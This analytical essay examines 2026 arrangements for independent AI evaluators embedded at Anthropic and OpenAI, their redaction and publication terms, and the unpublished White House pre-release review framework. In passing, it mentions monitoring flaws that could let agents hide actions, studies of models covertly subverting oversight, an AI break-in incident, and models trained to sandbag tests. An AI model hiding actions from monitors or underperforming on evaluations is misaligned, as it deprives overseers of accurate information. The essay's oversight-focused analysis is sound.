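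METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report. On 22 October the public got a broad summary, which was all that the evaluators had agreed to publish. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had.

Withholding the details in August was sensible, since they might have helped an attacker or a misbehaving agent. By October there was less reason to withhold them. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. If the patches worked, OpenAI could have published more about the old flaws at little risk, but the public had no way of knowing if they had failed. Either way, particular vulnerabilities could have been kept secret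 without concealing whether OpenAI had made redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### The September pledges

In a 12 September essay calling on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. He wrote that the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", Reuters reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for embedded evaluators.

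Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter that month. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

Independent evaluation then became one of four safety measures in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in late September. Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it sets no terms for the reviews. A company could therefore comply by hiring an evaluator for a week, letting it examine one minor system and publishing nothing. Amodei's and Altman's pledges were more demanding, but they too left the details to private negotiation.

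### The talks over editorial control

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its account relies mainly on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, less than a month after their leaders had promised evaluators independence. The companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators might take what they learned to rivals. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

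Anthropic replied that the description in the Reuters account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. This reply partly confirms the Reuters account. A company may reasonably be cautious with an evaluator it doesn't know, but a new evaluator also has the least power to resist pressure, and the public has no earlier work to judge it by.

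OpenAI replied that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms were better than those of its summer monitoring review.

The two companies' assurances depend on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Someone with knowledge of earlier dealings pointed out that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the company regards as crucial intellectual property. An evaluator could therefore be free to publish any conclusion but not the evidence for it.

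The negotiators also discussed preventing leaks by controlling the evaluators. Company employees might watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company might not be allowed into others until they finish. The second restriction seems reasonable and need not affect a report's contents. Observers are a more serious problem, because an employee may not voice doubts about a safeguard in front of a colleague from the legal department.

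Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. Her point applies even to a company that never asks for changes, because the company can choose a different evaluator next time.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

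Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The publication terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* are much closer to Amodei's pledge than those Reuters had described a few days earlier. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

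METR can also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the information itself. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish their results.

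Readers told that "independent evaluators" examined an Anthropic model therefore need to know which level the evaluators worked at. If a SecureBio review never appears, outsiders may not know whether it found nothing worth reporting or Anthropic refused permission to publish. There may be good reasons for the restriction, since SecureBio's findings about biological risks could themselves be hazardous. But the power to redact dangerous details would address that danger without the power to block the whole report.

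Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work but not their authority, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, while banks can't remove their inspectors.

### What METR could say about Anthropic in November

On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The reports did not come under the new terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, said the project had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from these reports, and it redacted heavily.

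METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI was responsible for much of the change. Redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates, and its researchers disagreed about some of the evidence.

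METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction summary. In it, METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

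McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing exactly what was driving the speedup would show others how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

His argument is strong because the evidence was itself the hazard. Unlike a flaw in a monitoring system, which stops being dangerous once someone fixes it, a method for speeding up AI research remains useful to any rival who learns it. But his safety and commercial reasons justify exactly the same cuts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and outsiders could not tell which reason was behind a particular redaction. METR could at least tell them how much was missing, which it could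 not do after the summer review at OpenAI.

The companion report shows that an outside reviewer can publicly disagree with a company under such terms. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public Risk Report could not have reached that judgement with the same confidence, because they had not seen the private version or the additional data that Anthropic gave METR.

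### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which had promised much more.

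The agreements cover different parts of OpenAI's work. In the table, alignment refers to whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; employees whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with redactions |
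| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved versions of the model, and the training, test and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

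METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR's October proposal, which was to survey misaligned behaviour broadly and study internal incidents. At the same time, METR was working at Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI and METR had preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but had not yet settled its scope. OpenAI and Transluce also planned a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access to the alignment tests and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

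Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire's agreement looks more like technical consulting than an audit. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal may be a sign of independence, but a firm that helps debug a training run is partly assessing its own work when it reports on the result.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cooling-off periods. The company has also published its procedures for employee discussions and publication. Outsiders can therefore examine many of the rules before any findings appear, which they could not do for the summer review.

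### What Apollo can publish

Apollo Research will publish one report on whether training encourages models to subvert oversight. Another will cover OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. Each report will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits publicly "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

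OpenAI can restrict what Apollo sees before Apollo writes anything. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

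OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rules for information from employees are stricter. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that her team ignored warnings from a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. If OpenAI has approved her, Apollo can listen, but before publishing her account it must either establish the facts independently or get OpenAI to formally attest to what she said.

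If Apollo found the ignored warnings in the monitoring records, it could publish the finding, although OpenAI might ask it to redact confidential details. If Apollo found no independent proof and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo would have to leave the story out, but it could tell readers about the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

There is a fair reason for this rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating someone else's story, and an evaluator should not publish gossip as a finding. But OpenAI could also refuse to confirm a true story because it is embarrassing, and a reader who learns only that the company declined cannot tell whether the story was true. The rule would be fairer if OpenAI had to say whether it disputed the statement, lacked the evidence to confirm it or considered the subject confidential.

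The attestation process could also expose the engineer. To ask for a confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and a small team may easily guess who said it. Employees had reason to worry about this in November, because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation.

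### Whether to accept limited terms

The three fired researchers all saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident. He called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why there were negotiations at all, given Altman's promise. The three are not neutral witnesses, since OpenAI had just fired them, but they knew from experience how it deals with evaluators.

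Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, compared the published terms with those of an ordinary job. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and it seemed to her that only two were allowed to talk to employees. She argued that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team meets. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

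Mowshowitz raised a more basic objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had given such checks as a main reason for embedding evaluators. Even an excellent study of one training run might not reveal whether managers had ignored the company's rules on releasing the model.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it is less convincing here because Altman did not promise a pilot.

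One argument for taking part is that without these agreements, which no law required OpenAI to sign, the public would have to rely even more on the company's own reports. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and thought their investigations valuable, even though he considered the pledge unfulfilled. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, called them reasonable collaborations that would be good as a first step towards broader ones. Terms can also improve with experience. METR could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions under the terms of the summer monitoring review, but in October OpenAI said that evaluators could disclose major ones.

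Accepting weak terms also has drawbacks. The company can tell customers and politicians, many of whom will never read the section on limitations, that independent experts work inside its offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted less access than that. Other companies may now offer the same terms and point out that a respected evaluator found them good enough.

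Apollo's right to describe its constraints is the best protection against this, provided Apollo uses it prominently. It may already have done so. If EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) is accurate, Apollo's head of research complained in early December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering one part of one model's training. Nightingale's researchers thought this narrow scope might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. A published complaint can pressure OpenAI during the pilot, and it gives readers an early reason not to treat an absence of bad findings as proof of safety.

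### GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and colleagues propose terms stricter in some respects than any of these agreements. They recommend that embedded assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each report would explain the scope, the findings and supporting evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. A regular schedule would make it harder for a company to delay an awkward report until public interest had faded, because readers would notice it was missing.

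The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. Anthropic's October terms for METR come close to this arrangement. Apollo's terms also ban removing unfavourable findings, but they give OpenAI more discretion to withhold evidence and nearly all the control over what employees' statements can contribute.

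Evaluators would get any additional information they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. These rules address the problem with the Hugging Face data better than any rule on redaction could, because evaluators would at least know what the developer had withheld and why.

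Charnock and colleagues also take the fear of leaks seriously, and most of their remedies do not restrict the published report. In patent lawsuits, experts inspect a rival's source code on secured computers, take no copies and have every inspection logged. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. An evaluator under a similar restriction might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately. These precautions would address much of what worried the companies in October without giving them control over an evaluator's text. They would not have helped with METR's November report, because the danger was in publishing the evidence.

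The recommendations also cover what happens after publication. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to review the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would state publicly which recommendations it would adopt and how, and then report its progress. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to publicly explain its fixes after the monitoring review, and a continuing assessment would have let METR and Redwood test them.

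A company that agrees to all this takes a legal risk that its competitors can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A detailed evaluation could become evidence in such a lawsuit. The GovAI paper suggests that evaluators notify the developer of any demand for their records, where the law allows, and ask courts to keep sensitive material confidential. The paper accepts that much of the risk will remain, because an assessment that could never find anything damaging would give the public no assurance.

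## The unpublished White House framework for reviewing AI models

The US government has its own arrangement for testing powerful AI models before release. In August 2026 the White House said it had finished the rules, but it did not publish them. OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators had limits, but the public learned more from them about who would examine what.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

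The order behind the framework is public. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the process to April, when the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about its cyber capabilities.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three lead agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies are the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

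The tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has reached the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify the threshold. It also mentions no other kind of danger, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners". These are organisations that receive the model early, partly so they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

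Trump's AI executive order seeks government access to frontier models 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the 30 days less precisely, as coming before any wider release. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 March could release it to partners on 31 March and to the public months later, because the order does not limit how long only partners can have it. According to Tom's Hardware, a draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days.

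The order does not specify what happens if a model does badly in the tests. It explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, so officials cannot use it to block a release. It does not require the government or the developer to publish the results or confirm that a review took place. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and must protect the confidentiality of any model they receive.

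### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, sent Anthropic a compulsory directive concerning two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Public access to both stopped worldwide within ninety minutes. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued to obtain the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the directive relied on an export-control authority that the government had never used to control access to an AI model.

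At first, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 only for trusted partners that government agencies had designated. The government did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them. On 30 June it lifted all export controls on both models.

OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners that the government had vetted. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) attributes this to informal negotiation, not a public order.

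These events cast some doubt on how voluntary the framework is. A developer may decline a review under the order, but it knows that the government cut off access to two models in an hour and a half. Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since its complaint does not identify any developer that the government punished for declining a review, and the export controls lasted only 18 days. But a threat can influence companies even if officials never repeat it, and without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell what would happen to a developer that refused.

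### What the public knows about the finished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had completed the framework on time. The official would not describe it, saying the government was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By 10 September the White House had still not released the text, CBS News reported.

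Three sources leaked some details of the framework to Axios, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). They said it covers only closed models, which the developer does not give out for others to run. The government would test these models in secure environments, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of them during the 30-day review.

None of this is in the order. If the sources are right, the exemption for open models is a serious gap, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it. Officials may have judged that no open model is dangerous enough to need review yet, but they have not published any such judgement.

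The table sets out what the public can see at each layer of the review.

| Layer | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The outline in the order | The framework's text and the threshold for a covered model |
| Fact of a review | Only what a developer or official chooses to reveal | A list of participating companies and reviewed models |
| Reviewers | The lead agencies and the role of the NSA's director | The trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them |
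| Evidence | The general subject of the tests | The tests and their results |
| Findings | No regular publication | Which models are covered, and why |
| Dissent | No regular publication | Disagreements among the agencies or with a developer |

The government does not usually hide the rules of a voluntary review. For example, anyone could read the procedure for the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers.

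### The attempt to obtain the text

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent four agencies Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the reviews. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold.

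The group wanted a quick answer because developers release new models every few weeks, and the reviews could be over before the public learned how they worked. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days, citing limited resources. The law allows ten days to answer a request for faster handling, and the Treasury and the Commerce bureau missed that deadline. The Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the group to send its request another way.

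Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. Its complaint sought the records by 30 September, and its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to order faster processing. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, published on Protect Democracy's website, Allen (2026) argued that the public should not have to trust the administration blindly, because it had previously retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology.

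In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office, writing for all four agencies, refused to release any of the records it had found.

The refusal covered 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) takes these figures from the letter and index that Protect Democracy posted online, and Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*, gives the same totals. The index is a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, without revealing its contents. It contains three kinds of record:

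| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 |

### Do the exemptions fit the records?

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified for national security. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage". That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. The document may also mention the classified threshold, but then the agencies could remove those passages and release the rest. The law requires them to release any part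 they can reasonably separate, and they say there is none. That is surprising for a seven-page document meant to explain how companies can take part in a voluntary programme.

Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by protecting those that do. That law could cover something a company told the government in confidence, but it is less clear why it would cover rules the government wrote.

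Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. A company has a fair reason to keep its customers' names from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing among those customers.

Exemption 5 protects private discussions within the government, including legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well, because the draft includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It fits the finished framework less well. If the government has shared the framework with selected AI companies, as Protect Democracy alleges, the framework is hard to describe as a private discussion. But the privilege for presidential communications can extend to final documents, so the government may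 have a stronger argument under that privilege.

The draft order is also the only record the government identified as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A voluntary programme may need little authority, since any agency can ask a company for help. But Protect Democracy also wants to know what authority lets officials influence who receives a commercial product, and the public cannot read the answer. The narrowed request covered records of the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE that the government had given to AI companies, but the index lists no record described as those terms.

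The refusal still revealed that the messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing partners before they had finished the rules, and they were still doing so in mid-September. The index also suggests that partners come from the developers' existing customers, which the order does not say.

In the documents it reviewed for its report of 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge could settle some of these questions by reading the seven pages in private, though Protect Democracy would still not see them. The judge would mainly have to decide whether a description of a procedure contains anything dangerous, which would not require understanding the physics of a bomb, as Judge Warren's case did in 1979.

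### The case for keeping the reviews secret

The government's best argument for secrecy applies to the tests. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that classifying the tests stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Developers also cannot train a model to pass tests they have never seen. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has similarly defended its secrecy by saying that national security tests could contain classified information.

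Secrecy can also protect the head start the reviews are meant to give defenders. Suppose a hospital network gets a covered model three weeks before its release and uses it to find flaws in its own software. If the government announced the model's capabilities on the first day, criminals would know they had three weeks to exploit such flaws before the network repaired them. Thieves could also use a list of partners to work out where to look for a model not yet on sale. The risk of theft is a better reason to withhold the names than protecting customer lists, but it mostly disappears once the developer releases the model.

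A voluntary scheme also has to attract developers. A company may be more willing to submit an unfinished model if a bad result will stay private, especially when it could still fix the problem. This is a reason to keep individual results confidential for a while, but customers may then start using a model without knowing about a serious weakness the government has found.

None of these reasons supports hiding the whole framework. Attackers gain nothing from knowing how many days an agency has to answer a developer, whether the developer can appeal, or which office keeps the records. These rules could matter a lot to a company deciding whether to take part.

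### Unequal knowledge and unchecked discretion

Hickok points out that participating companies will presumably learn how their own models score, while the public will not. Some of the people who built a model may not learn its score either, because they lack security clearances. Many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure will also lack clearances. Protect Democracy adds that competitors do not know what the trusted partners know, and that independent software developers seem to have no way to become partners.

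This could undermine the order's aim of having agencies help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. If partners come mainly from the developers' customer lists, a small utility that has never bought anything from Anthropic or OpenAI may not be considered. Published criteria would at least show it how to apply.

Early access also gives partners a commercial advantage, because they can improve their products or defences before their rivals. The officials who help choose partners are therefore distributing this advantage without any public standard. In its request, Protect Democracy cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies donated to his political interests, and worried that such ties could affect which AI companies received favourable treatment. It offered no evidence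 that a donation had affected a review, and perhaps none has. But even officials who chose partners fairly could not easily prove it, because the public cannot compare their choices with the rules.

The NSA's role creates another difficulty, because a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it with both defence and attack. The NSA could have the model during the 30 days, before almost anyone else. The order makes this access subject to appropriate "use" requirements. These may limit the government to testing, or they may let the NSA keep the flaws it finds and use them against foreign targets instead of reporting them to the software's makers. The government could publish a sentence saying which is true without revealing any flaws.

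Outside checks are also weak. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, whose audits had exposed weaknesses in the virus reviews. Protect Democracy similarly points out that courts cannot review a decision that outsiders don't know about.

According to Protect Democracy, safety researchers studying the Hugging Face break-in could not tell whether the government tests for that kind of failure. The order refers only to cyber capabilities, so the agencies may test whether a model can break into a network without testing whether it will do so unasked.

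The White House Accord does not fill these gaps. The steps its signatories agreed to on 3 December, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the year, concern the companies' own controls (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

### Public thresholds with classified tests

One possible compromise is to publish the threshold for a covered model but keep the tests secret. Ordinary export-control rules work similarly. The Commerce Department publishes technical limits that manufacturers can compare with their own products, while the intelligence used to set those limits can stay classified.

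The rules on AI chips show both the advantages and the drawbacks. In October 2022 the department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded two published limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, with a connection speed below the second limit. A year later the department removed connection speed from the rule, so the restrictions covered the A800 too.

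Publishing the limits made the rule easier to avoid, but it also let outsiders see the loophole and argue for closing it. If the limits had been secret, Nvidia would have had to ask officials about each new chip, and its competitors could not have known whether they were getting the same answer.

Cyber capability is harder to define than the speed of a chip. An engineer can measure how fast a chip exchanges data without seeing any secret test. If a rule covered any model scoring above 60% on a test with classified questions, developers could not tell whether it applied to their models. The government could instead set a limit based on the amount of computing used in training, as California does, but that is only a rough guide to how well a model attacks networks. Such a limit might miss a small model trained specially for hacking and cover a large model with little hacking skill.

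The government could instead describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI did for its Critical level of cyber capability. Developers would still disagree about borderline cases, and the NSA would still need secret tests to decide them. But a developer could estimate in advance whether its model would qualify, and Congress could ask whether the threshold was too high.

Some developers might design a model to stay just below a published threshold. This may matter less for AI than for chips, because a developer who really removes a model's ability to attack well-defended systems has given the government much of what it wanted. The danger is that a model only appears less capable, perhaps because someone has trained it to do badly on certain tasks. Classified tests that change from time to time would help catch this, which is another reason to publish the threshold but not the test questions.

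The June directive to Anthropic shows that an export-control agency can also act without a public threshold. The bureau that issued it publishes the limits on chips, but it addressed this directive to one company. A published definition of a covered model would have let Anthropic and its customers compare the directive with that definition, though it would not have prevented the directive.

Protect Democracy asks for less than this compromise. It requests only the procedure, the participants, the terms and the legal basis, which would leave the threshold secret. The government could therefore publish most of the rules without first deciding whether publishing the threshold is safe.

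### What government testers publish

Britain's AI Security Institute has published evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, two of the models that have caused the most concern about cyberattacks. A government can therefore report publicly on such models and still choose which test details to withhold. These reports make it hard to defend a policy of publishing no results, although they do not prove that every result is safe to publish.

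The US has a comparable body in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It used to publish reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

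Lack of money and staff may be part of the explanation. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. But a staff shortage would not explain why the centre could not publish a short summary of work it had already done.

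The centre also has little formal power over the framework. Under the order, the agencies in charge only have to consult its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific body with a record of publishing. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency used to secrecy, makes the main decision about which models are covered.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which the government crashes cars and tells the public what happened. The comparison is useful but incomplete because, unlike a crash-test result, a detailed report on a model's successful attack could help someone repeat it. The government can avoid this by publishing the kind of task, the success rate and the main uncertainties, and leaving out the steps.

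Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings the technology industry disliked. Others think a closer connection with the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could be right. Because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well in its tests, did badly or was never tested.
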